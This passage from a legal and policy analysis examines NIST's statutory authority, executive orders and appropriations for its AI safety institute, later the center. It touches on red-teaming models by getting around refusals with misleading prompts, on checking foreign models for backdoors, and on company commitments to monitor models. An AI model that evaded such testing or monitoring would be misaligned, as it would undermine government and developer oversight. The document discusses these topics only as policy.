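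A critic could argue that neither paragraph (b)(8) nor section 278h-1(b) covers a confidential finding about one model. The first lets NIST develop methods for testing systems, and the second lets it support research, best practices and voluntary standards. When Congress wanted NIST to evaluate individual products, it gave NIST explicit power to do so in paragraph (c)(30), which covers promising inventions submitted by inventors and small companies. NIST has made a similar distinction in its consortium, whose members must include in their public statements that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium," according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

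The critic could also argue that the testbed clause does not cover the dangers of a model that works properly. The clause covers conditions that may lead to "failure in, malfunction of, or attacks on" AI systems, and a model that gives accurate advice on growing a virus has not failed, malfunctioned or been attacked. On this view, measuring how much the model would help a terrorist is a threat assessment and belongs with the defense and intelligence agencies.

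Proposals for new legislation provide some further, weaker support. In 2024 senators from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* to establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools, and a committee sent it to the full Senate that December. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* asked Congress to permanently authorize an agency to evaluate frontier models for national-security and public-safety risks. Such proposals do not prove that NIST lacked the power, because people also seek laws to secure funding and make an office harder to close, and courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress did not pass.

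On the other hand, NIST can hardly develop a good test without trying it on the kinds of models it is meant to test. If researchers write 200 virology questions and run them only on older models that get almost all of them wrong, they learn little about whether the test can distinguish a somewhat capable model from a very capable one. The newest models are often the most informative, and some are unreleased. Testing them is therefore part of developing the method, even if it also produces a result about one company's product.

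NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, have also tested individual products for decades. In the early 1950s the bureau tested AD-X2, a powder that a California company marketed as extending the life of car batteries, and found it worthless. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, in 1953 and reinstated him after scientists protested. Weeks complained that the bureau had ignored the judgment of the market, not that it lacked the legal power to test the powder. Since 2000 NIST has tested facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, including prototypes, and has published the results under the developers' names. The facial recognition tests are a close precedent for evaluating an unreleased AI model, although they measure accuracy rather than danger.

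The argument about malfunction is harder to answer, but "safety" in section 278h-1 can mean more than that a system works as designed. Congress listed it alongside security and control, and included benchmarks for "safety assurance." A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what other people could do with it. Part of the work fits even the narrower meaning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers try to get around the refusals with misleading prompts. A tester who succeeds has found the kind of weakness to adversarial attack that Congress mentioned.

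Weapons work also has a precedent. In 1949 Congress provided for a building at the National Bureau of Standards suitable for use as a guided-missile laboratory, costing up to $1.9 million, according to a note to the statutes on GovInfo. This shows that Congress did not regard a measurement agency as unfit for military research. But a critic could argue that weapons work at the bureau was exceptional, because Congress passed a specific law for the building and the bureau's missile and weapons-fuse divisions moved to the Defense Department in 1953.

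The institute's own notices do not settle the question. In October 2024, the institute asked for advice on AI models that could help design pathogens or toxins, partly to guide its "biosecurity evaluations." The notice, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, cited no statute. The omission means little because an agency needs hardly any power to ask for public comments, but NIST missed a chance to explain how such evaluations fit its authority.

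The January 2026 notice on AI agents comes closer to an explanation. In it, NIST cited section 278h-1(b) and mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the possible consequences of security flaws. But the notice was about protecting agents from hijacking and similar failures, and NIST told respondents not to send comments on people misusing agents for cyberattacks. It is therefore better evidence that NIST may test a model's defenses than that it may measure what a model could do for an attacker if it complied with the attacker's requests.

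NIST has continued to treat national security as part of its work. When it renamed the consortium in May 2026, it allowed for separate national-security research groups, whose members it could admit at its sole discretion and under additional security requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). An agency's consistent practice can help persuade a court, but it cannot expand the authority a statute grants.

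In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. The Court also recognized that Congress can deliberately leave a choice to an agency. Section 278h-1 does this by letting the director add research areas that he or she considers critical to trustworthy AI. A court could still ask whether weapons-related testing was really about trustworthy AI, but the director would have more discretion than an official interpreting an unclear word.

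The broader reading seems better as long as the developer consents, because the organic statute's purposes include public safety, NIST can advise other agencies, and Congress specifically mentioned AI safety and security. The case for this reading is strongest when the center is developing or checking a test, and weaker when it runs a finished test on one model only to help officials decide whether they are comfortable with its release.

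The government's legal position would become weaker still if testing stopped being voluntary in practice. If the White House told developers that they would lose federal contracts unless the center had cleared their models, a company could argue that the government was using a research statute to run a licensing system. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. Sections 272 and 278h-1 contain nothing close to clear permission to license AI models.

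### Powers that Congress did not give NIST

Neither section lets NIST inspect a developer's offices or computers, fine a company, delay or block a release, or force a developer to hand over a model or explain how it was trained. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the center can still test any version available to the public and publish its findings.

The power to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" does not fill this gap, because it extends only to the purposes of NIST's organic statute, which are measurement, research and help for industry. The secretary could not fill the gap by regulation either. The statute's section on regulations deals with matters such as fees and the accuracy of measuring standards that people submit for checking, and courts would not read it as including a power to punish AI developers.

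Congress has given NIST compulsory powers to investigate building failures. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets NIST's investigators enter the site of a serious failure, inspect records and subpoena evidence. NIST can then recommend changes to building codes but cannot require them. Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI, so if an AI system caused a disaster, NIST's investigators would need the developer's cooperation or another agency's legal powers.

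Companies that do cooperate have limited statutory protection for the information they share. Section 272(e) bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information to regulate anyone if it was shared to help NIST develop voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. It does not cover AI testing in general. A developer that lets the center test its model for biological risks would have to rely on the terms of its agreement and on general trade secret laws. That could matter to a company whose results might interest export control officials, who work in the same department as the center.

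## Executive Order 14110 and the presidential instructions that replaced it

NIST's statutes let its director choose most of the agency's AI work. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden made several of those choices for the director and set deadlines for the work.

Each of these instructions, or taskings, assigned a job to a particular official or agency, usually with a deadline. Section 4.1 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is typical. In it, Biden told the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, to establish a set of guidelines within 270 days, by 26 July 2024, and to coordinate with the secretaries of energy and homeland security. The law firm Brownstein summarized the order in a chart that lists each directive with its section, agencies and timeline.

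Biden addressed the secretary because NIST's functions legally belong to the secretary. His own authority to give the instructions was less specific. The order opens with the usual formula, citing the Constitution and the laws of the United States without naming a statute. When presidents direct how officials use their powers, they rely on the constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Legal scholars disagree about how far this authority extends when a law gives a power specifically to a secretary. Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 2001 that courts should normally read such laws as letting the president direct the secretary's decision. Kevin Stack, a law professor, argued in 2006 that they should do so only if the law mentions the president. The dispute made little practical difference to NIST, because Raimondo supported the work and Biden could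 have dismissed her if she had not.

Biden cited the Defense Production Act to compel companies to report on their largest models. He cited no statute for NIST's assignments in section 4.1 of Executive Order 14110 and did not need one, because NIST could already write voluntary guidelines.

Biden's order, like nearly every executive order, had a clause making it subject to existing law and available money. If NIST's statutes had not allowed an assignment, the secretary would have had to follow the statutes, and if money had run out, NIST could have done less. If NIST missed a deadline, the White House could press the secretary, but no company or member of the public could ask a court to enforce the deadline.

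### What Biden asked NIST to do

The table lists the main assignments. The third column gives the closest power NIST had without the order.

| Assignment and section | Deadline | Power without the order | Status on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI companion to the risk framework, 4.1(a)(i)(A) | 26 July 2024 | Clear. Congress had required the framework itself. | Final, July 2024 |
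| Secure-development guidance for AI, 4.1(a)(i)(B) | 26 July 2024 | Clear, under NIST's computer security functions | Final, July 2024 |
| Initiative on evaluation guidance and benchmarks, 4.1(a)(i)(C) | 26 July 2024 | Clear, under section 278h-1(b) | Under way, with no fixed end |
| Red-teaming guidelines, 4.1(a)(ii) | 26 July 2024 | Clear for voluntary guidelines | Second draft |
| Testbeds, 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | 26 July 2024 | Clear, under section 278h-1(g) | One software tool available, work continuing |
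| Screening of synthetic DNA orders, 4.4(b)(ii) | 27 April 2024 | Probable, as standards work with industry | Under way |
| Report on synthetic content, 4.5(a) | 26 June 2024 | Clear | Final public overview, November 2024 |
| Guidance on synthetic content, 4.5(b) | 180 days after the report | Clear | Partly covered by the same overview |
| Guidelines on differential privacy, 9(b) | 29 October 2024 | Clear | Draft |
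| Plan for global AI standards, 11(b) | 26 July 2024 | Clear for NIST's part | Final, July 2024 |

On the day of the main deadline, NIST released final versions of three documents. The first, the companion to the risk framework, lists 12 risks of generative AI, such as confident false answers, and about 200 things organizations can do about them. The second added advice on AI to NIST's guide for writing secure software, including how to protect training data from tampering. The third, the global standards plan, set out how American officials and experts should work with other countries and private standards bodies.

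NIST also released Dioptra, free software for measuring how well a model withstands different kinds of attack. This was a modest response to Biden's request that NIST work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to develop test environments.

The red-teaming guidelines took longer. Red-teaming is structured testing to find a system's flaws, often by people acting as attackers. Biden was especially concerned about "dual-use foundation models," large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous capabilities. The institute released a first draft on managing the misuse of such models in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. Comments on the second draft were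 open until 15 March.

Biden asked NIST only to begin two of the assignments. Section 4.1 required only "launching" the initiative on benchmarks, which was to focus on harmful capabilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons. NIST started new evaluation programs in spring 2024. Biden also told NIST to "initiate an effort" with companies that make DNA to order, so that they could better screen their customers and the sequences requested. In February 2024, NIST signed a two-year research agreement on this with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit. Both assignments were complete in a narrow sense well before Biden left office, though the useful work had barely started.

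Executive Order 14110 first required the Commerce Department to report to White House officials on existing ways to label AI-generated content, trace its origin and detect it, and on ways to stop models from producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. The department then had to develop guidance on the same subjects. NIST's November 2024 overview covers these subjects and arguably satisfied part of both requirements. The order also required periodic updates to the guidance until it was revoked.

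NIST could have done almost all of this without the order. DNA screening is the hardest assignment to fit under NIST's statutes, because it concerns what a criminal might do with a model's advice more than the model itself. Even there, NIST was helping an industry develop voluntary specifications, which is ordinary work for the agency.

NIST could not have given other departments instructions, however. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to build NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and told White House officials to then coordinate steps toward making parts of those guidelines mandatory. He also told the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider changing them in light of the synthetic-content guidance. A power company or a federal contractor might eventually have had to follow advice that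 NIST wrote as voluntary. After the revocation, NIST could still write the advice, but those officials no longer had orders to use it.

### The national security memorandum

In section 4.8 of the order, Biden asked his advisers to draft a memorandum on AI and national security within 270 days, covering military and intelligence work. He signed the finished memorandum on 24 October 2024, about three months after the draft was due. The final version also named the institute, which the order had not done, and gave it detailed instructions.

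Biden told Commerce, acting through the institute, to serve as the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The institute was to lead unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or could act dangerously on their own. The Energy Department would lead testing for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of cyber capabilities. If the institute or another agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would normally be the one to tell the developer.

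Biden also gave the institute until 22 April 2025, 180 days after he signed the memorandum, to issue guidance for developers on managing the risks of their models and to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when he signed, and it published results for one model from each company before the end of 2024. The testing program therefore predated the memorandum, which was probably more useful inside the government, where it settled which agency should deal with developers first.

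Biden had requested the national security memorandum on AI in Executive Order 14110, but it was a separate presidential instruction, so revoking the order did not automatically revoke it. In the same order that revoked 14110, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The later review of actions taken under 14110 could also cover the AI memorandum. Neither of Trump's January orders named the memorandum, and the White House does not appear to have announced whether it withdrew or kept it.

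The uncertainty about the memorandum matters less because Lutnick could use his own powers as secretary to designate the center as industry's main contact for testing, as he did in June 2025, or to take that role away.

### What the revocation changed

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. He told three advisers to identify actions taken under 14110 that conflicted with or hindered his new AI policy, or might do so. NIST summarizes that policy as sustaining and enhancing America's global dominance in AI. That goal is broad enough that officials could use it to object to almost anything.

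Agency heads then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" the actions the advisers identified, or propose doing so, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. If they could not finish immediately, they had to offer any exemptions that existing rules and policies allowed. They could do all of this only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law."

Trump singled out two policies by number, memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, which covered how agencies use and buy AI. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise them, according to the copy of his order on CustomsMobile. The office issued replacements in early April, about ten days late. Trump did not single out any of NIST's documents. NIST could have withdrawn them quickly, because agencies do not usually have to seek public comment before dropping voluntary guidance, though they do before repealing a regulation.

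Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January 2025 immediately ended NIST's duties under it. Biden had asked for a report on how Commerce was carrying out the global standards plan, due 180 days after the plan's completion. Counted from the plan's release on 26 July 2024, the deadline was 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation. If Commerce had not yet sent the report when the order was revoked, it no longer had to.

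Finished documents stayed in place unless NIST withdrew them, and some gained new legal uses. In June 2025, Texas enacted an AI law that offers companies a defense in certain cases if they find a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative-AI companion or a similar framework. NIST had written the companion at Biden's request. Trump cancelled that request five months before Texas enacted its law, but lawmakers in the state, where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, evidently still found the companion useful. The law refers to the companion's most recent version, so NIST could still change what counts as compliance by revising it.

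NIST also kept its statutory power to finish what it had started. In March 2025 it published final guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit how much published data can reveal about any one person. Biden's order had set a deadline of October 2024, so NIST finished more than four months late, about six weeks after the order was revoked. Apparently nobody senior in the new administration objected to NIST continuing the work.

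Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not affect the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had written to meet a duty in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Because the framework was not an action taken under 14110, the review in Executive Order 14179 did not clearly cover it, and Trump's White House had to ask for changes to it separately.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump called for an AI action plan in Executive Order 14179, and the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST may make these changes as long as the framework keeps the definitions Congress required. A copy of the plan appears as *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies run by a research group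 at Georgetown University.

The plan also gave the center several jobs by name:

- **Frontier models.** The center should lead evaluations of national-security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.
- **Foreign models.** It should look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, including systems used in American infrastructure, and track how widely people adopt them.
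- **Chinese censorship.** It should study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and publish the results as appropriate.
- **Evaluation methods.** It should hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can compare notes on testing AI.
- **Research.** It should work with the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation on understanding and controlling AI systems.

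The first of these is very close to what Biden had asked for nine months earlier. Trump's advisers dropped some of Biden's language about safety but still wanted government experts to test powerful American models with their developers' help. The work on Chinese models was the largest addition. It was also the furthest from NIST's usual work, because studying how many American companies use a foreign model is more like market research than measurement.

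The White House called these "recommended policy actions," a weaker term than the "shall" in an executive order. Most had no deadline. But NIST officials seem to have treated them as instructions, since NIST's public list puts the plan first under "Executive Orders and Directions." The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and lists model evaluations and new standards among the agencies' responses.

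When the center announced new testing agreements with three companies in May 2026, NIST said it had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the plan and Lutnick's directives, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). An instruction to the center could therefore affect a developer, but only if the developer agreed to the new terms.

The plan left the administration free to restrict the center's publications, which it did in June 2026. The words "as appropriate" let officials decide against publication, and the recommendation covered only Chinese models. Even a firmer recommendation would not have given the center's staff a legal right to publish over their superiors' objections.

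### The June 2026 order

By 2026, leading models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities very quickly, and Trump wanted the government to see such models early. On 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 sets up two main projects, both due within 60 days.

The first was a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which ones were powerful enough to call "covered frontier models." The second was a voluntary framework that would let developers ask the government whether a model qualified and, if it did, give the government early access. The government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to other "trusted partners," organizations that get a model early so they can, for example, repair their own systems. The public might get the model later still.

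Trump put these projects under the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. He required them to consult several White House officials and, through NIST's director, Commerce, but he did not mention the center.

NIST had an even smaller role in applying the results. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a covered frontier model after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and other defense officials as appropriate, but not NIST. In section 2, Trump also told Treasury to create a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities with the AI industry. Commerce was not among the agencies he required Treasury to consult.

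A year earlier, the Action Plan had put the center in charge of testing frontier models for national-security risks in general. The new order left that recommendation in place but gave the lead on cyber risks to agencies with classified expertise and far more money. This is defensible on technical grounds, because the NSA knows more about offensive hacking than NIST does and the most sensitive tests could not be public anyway. But it makes the center's position less clear, since a developer with a new model could reasonably wonder whether to approach the center, the NSA or both.

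The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it did not change the center's work on biological and chemical risks. It also preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. NIST can still test a model's cyber capabilities under its own statutes if the developer agrees, and the lead agencies can involve the center in their work. In August 2026 an official said the administration had finalized the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

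Trump pulled an earlier version of the order on 21 May, reportedly because he worried that it would hold back American companies competing with China. That version would have asked for up to 90 days of access, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump cut this to 30 days in the version he signed. Section 3 of the signed order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

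Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that does not take part. Agencies could create incentives, such as favoring participants when buying AI systems. A small purchasing preference might fit within existing procurement law, but a threat to keep an untested model off the market would need statutory authority that neither NIST nor the three lead agencies clearly have.

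### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published an agreement that he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it, and *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, lists the six other signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorized hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes these commitments at length, and none of them gives NIST or the center a task.

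The center could in principle help with the third commitment, since the companies may choose an "evaluator" instead of an auditor and NIST may work for private firms. But the outside evaluator checks a company's controls, which is different from testing a model. It might involve reading internal logs, interviewing engineers and finding out whether anyone fixed the problems the monitoring caught. An office with $10 million a year could hardly do that for six companies on top of its other work. NIST would be better placed to write the methods private auditors use.

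As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then it had set up an AI task force, which could have given the center a role. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The first two are among the center's main subjects, but the task force gave the assignment to the council rather than the center, though the council may well ask the center for evidence.

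In December, the task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed on dates with the companies. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are to follow by the end of January. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

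Some of the center's staff may work on the accord anyway. If the administration has moved three senior officials to the White House, as Reuters relayed in October, it could ask them to help check whether the companies keep their promises. They would do this on their new supervisors' instructions, which later supervisors could change.

### Whether one president's instructions are sturdier than another's

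Trump's instructions are legally no more durable than Biden's. A president can revoke an executive order, their own or a predecessor's, by signing another. In 2000 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a presidential directive has the same legal effect whether or not it is called an executive order, so Biden's memorandum was no weaker than his order merely because it was a memorandum. The Action Plan is weaker mainly because it makes recommendations.

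The June 2026 order also has the same protective clauses as Biden's. A developer could not rely on the order in court if the NSA refused to look at its model, and NIST's director could not use the order to demand a larger role.

Some presidential instructions last much longer than others. In February 2019, Trump ordered NIST to write a plan for federal work on AI standards, which it finished that August. In a December 2020 order, he set out principles for how agencies use AI, which NIST later reflected in the risk framework. NIST still lists both orders and marks neither as rescinded, although Biden had four years to revoke them. Trump campaigned against Executive Order 14110 and revoked it on his first day back in office. The 2019 order's uncontroversial subject probably protected it better than any legal wording could have.

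An instruction can also weaken while the president who gave it is still in office. Trump never revoked the Action Plan's assignment of frontier-model evaluations to the center, but he later signed an order giving the most urgent part of the subject to other agencies, and then an accord under which the companies hire their own auditors.

Assignments that overlap with a statutory duty, such as maintaining the risk framework, are safer. But the center's clearest current assignments, in the Action Plan and Lutnick's directives, are mostly for work that Congress permitted but did not require. A new secretary could redirect the center away from that work with an internal memorandum, even if the president revoked nothing.

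## How the institute was paid for, and whether that was lawful

Biden and Trump both gave the office work to do, but neither could fund it by signing an instruction. NIST had to pay for the institute from money Congress had already appropriated for the agency or from another federal fund that could lawfully help, and it used both.

### The rules on spending appropriated money

Under section 1301 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, an agency may use an appropriation only for the purposes for which Congress made it. Congress rarely spells out every purpose, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has a test for doubtful cases. The expense must be reasonably related to the appropriation, must not be forbidden by another law, and must not already be covered by a more specific appropriation. NIST could not pay AI researchers from its construction money,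 for example, because Congress provides that money for buildings.

Section 1341, part of the Antideficiency Act, bars federal employees from spending or committing more money than Congress has appropriated, or any money before Congress has appropriated it. An agency must report any violation to Congress and the president, and an official who knowingly and willfully breaks the rule commits a crime.

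Within these limits, an agency has wide discretion over a lump sum. The leading case is *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had used its general appropriation to run a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress had heard about the program in budget hearings but had never authorized it or set money aside for it. When the service closed the program in 1985 to use the staff elsewhere, families sued. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review how the service had divided its lump sum. An agency must still obey its statutes, and Congress can write restrictions on the money into the appropriations act.

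The institute was in much the same position as the children's program. NIST pays its scientists mainly from an account called Scientific and Technical Research and Services. For fiscal 2026, Congress put $1,249,239,000 into this account for NIST's "necessary expenses," according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). Congress has told NIST to work on AI measurement, so the salary of someone who measures the behavior of AI models is a necessary expense. Because the purpose rule applies to the work, it does not matter that Congress never authorized the office that employs that person.

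But NIST cannot use its general appropriation to pay for work that its statutes do not allow. If a court decided that NIST had no power to test how useful a model is to weapons makers, NIST could not lawfully pay for those tests from this account. *Lincoln v. Vigil* also lets NIST move the money to other research, so it helps an administration that wants to close the center as much as one that wants to keep it.

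### The first four months

When Commerce announced the institute in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024, Congress had not yet passed NIST's regular appropriation for the year. In early March 2024 the department was still running on stopgap funding at fiscal 2023 levels, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*.

NIST does not appear to have separately reported what it spent on the institute in those months. The money most likely came from the research account, which held both the stopgap funding and any unspent money from earlier years. The costs were probably small, since the institute had no named director until February and could borrow existing NIST staff.

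The best evidence on the year as a whole is *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation to NIST's advisory committee in June 2024. It describes a "reprogramming of NIST base STRS funding to launch U.S. AI Safety Institute." STRS is NIST's research account, and reprogramming means moving money from one use to another within the same appropriation. Moving money between appropriations is a transfer, which an agency can make only if a statute allows it.

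The institute got no additional money from Congress in its first year. Funding for NIST's laboratory programs fell from $890.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $857.2 million in fiscal 2024, and NIST planned to use up to $10 million of the 2024 money for the institute. If it used the full $10 million, the rest of the laboratory programs had about $43 million less than the year before.

Stopgap laws also usually bar agencies from starting any project or activity for which money was not available the previous year. A critic could have cited this restriction against the institute, which was new. NIST had a good answer, because the restriction depends on whether money had been available for the work, even if no separate office existed to do it. NIST was already working on AI and could have spent its fiscal 2023 appropriation on AI evaluation.

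In December 2023, Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, led a letter to NIST's director about research funding that the institute planned to give outside organizations. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, a summary by an association of social science organizations, lists several of their concerns about the field, including that AI safety researchers often cited one another's findings without rigorous criticism and disagreed about basic definitions. The lawmakers asked for a briefing on how NIST would choose what to fund and ensure the quality of the research.

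A NIST spokesperson reportedly replied that the agency was considering a competitive process and had not decided anything. This partly answered the concern about favoritism, but competition does not ensure good research if the reviewers share the applicants' assumptions.

In their letter, the members objected that NIST might commit public money before it had a sound way of judging the work. They did not challenge NIST's legal power to make awards, and an agency can sometimes justify an award without competition.

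### What "up to $10 million" means

Congress passed NIST's fiscal 2024 appropriation in March 2024. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* put the institute's share at up to $10 million. That figure appears in the explanatory statement, where the appropriations committees describe how they expect agencies to use the money, but not in the act itself.

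Congress did the same for fiscal 2026. The act gives NIST a lump sum and never names the center. The center's share appears only in the explanatory statement, which allots at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The statement then assigns up to $10 million to expanding that work through the center. Roll Call's description of "up to $10 million" appropriated for the center is common shorthand for this arrangement.

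| Fiscal year | NIST's laboratory programs | Sum for the office | Where the sum appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $857.2 million | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement |
| 2025 | $857.2 million | None specified | Full-year stopgap law, with no new explanatory statement |
| 2026 | $843.9 million | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement |
| 2027 | $725.4 million proposed by the House committee | Up to $15 million proposed | House committee report; no full-year act by 5 December 2026 |

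Section 4 of each act gives the explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a conference committee, the group of members who settle differences between House and Senate bills. The Congressional Record (2024) restates the section for fiscal 2024. A conference committee's statement is not itself law, so giving the explanatory statement the same effect does not make it law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil*, the Supreme Court endorsed the rule that such documents do not legally bind an agency when Congress has appropriated a lump sum.

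Congress can make part of an explanatory statement binding by adopting it in the act itself. The 2026 act did this in its paragraph on NIST's research account, which required NIST to spend $405,331,366 on local projects "in the amounts, specified in the table" in the statement. The act contains no such language for the center's $10 million.

"Up to" also makes the sum a ceiling, so NIST could spend $4 million on the center, or nothing, and stay within it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to refuse to spend an appropriation. But if NIST spent the center's share on quantum computing instead, it would still be using the lump sum for a purpose Congress allowed. That would be politically awkward because the explanatory statement sets a $55 million minimum for AI, though NIST could meet the minimum without funding the center.

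Agencies usually follow these statements anyway, because the committees that write them also write next year's budget. Members can cut an office's funding or write an ignored instruction into the next act. In an April letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center, which fairly describes what they expected NIST to do.

Winfree's first funding claim, in National Review in October 2024, was that Congress had "never appropriated any funding" for the institute. Seven months earlier, the committees had assigned it up to $10 million. He was right only in the narrow sense that the act contained no line for the institute. Most offices inside agencies have no such line, and NIST did not need one to spend its general appropriation on work that its statutes allowed.

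### Fiscal 2025 and 2027

For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration proposed an increase of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, part of it for the institute, according to Szakal. NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024) record that its director, Laurie Locascio, told the advisory committee that members of Congress had voiced support for NIST's work. Congress did not provide the increase and instead passed a full-year stopgap law that held most accounts at their fiscal 2024 levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

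The office depended most on NIST's own choices in fiscal 2025, because there was no new explanatory statement that year. NIST could keep funding the office from the lump sum, and apparently did while Trump's appointees decided what to do with it, but the committees had not set a new figure for NIST to follow.

For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programs by about $115 million (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The request is strong evidence that the administration wanted the center to do more, whatever it thought of the center's publications.

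The $11.0 million starting figure is above the $10 million ceiling for fiscal 2026. Gates and Szakal did not explain the difference, which could come from another year's budget or from how NIST counts shared costs. If NIST spent $11 million from its 2026 appropriation, it would have exceeded the committees' ceiling but not the appropriation itself, and that alone would not have violated section 1341.

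In its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee proposed $15 million for the center. It told NIST to use part of that for grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify where the chips are, which would leave less than $15 million for testing models. The committee also wrote that NIST "shall" create a voluntary security framework for AI within 180 days of the act, but this instruction is not legally binding unless Congress adopts it in the act itself.

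Congress had not finished any of this by December. It passed a stopgap law in early September that funds the government through 11 December 2026 (Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The center can continue on existing funding in the meantime, but NIST cannot count on the $28 million request or the $15 million proposal. If funding lapses, the Antideficiency Act will stop most of the center's work, except what NIST can pay for with unspent money. NIST may have some left from earlier years because Congress appropriates the research account "to remain available until expended."

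### Notice to the appropriations committees

Congress restricted the use of NIST's lump sum in the act itself. Section 505 of the fiscal 2026 act bars agencies from using money through the kinds of reprogramming it lists unless they notify the House and Senate appropriations committees 30 days in advance. Earlier acts contained a similar section 505, though details such as the length of notice have varied.

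The parts of the 2026 list that matter most to the center cover reprogrammings that:

- start or eliminate a program, project or activity;
- relocate an office or employees;
- reorganize or rename offices, programs or activities;
- increase an existing program by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less.

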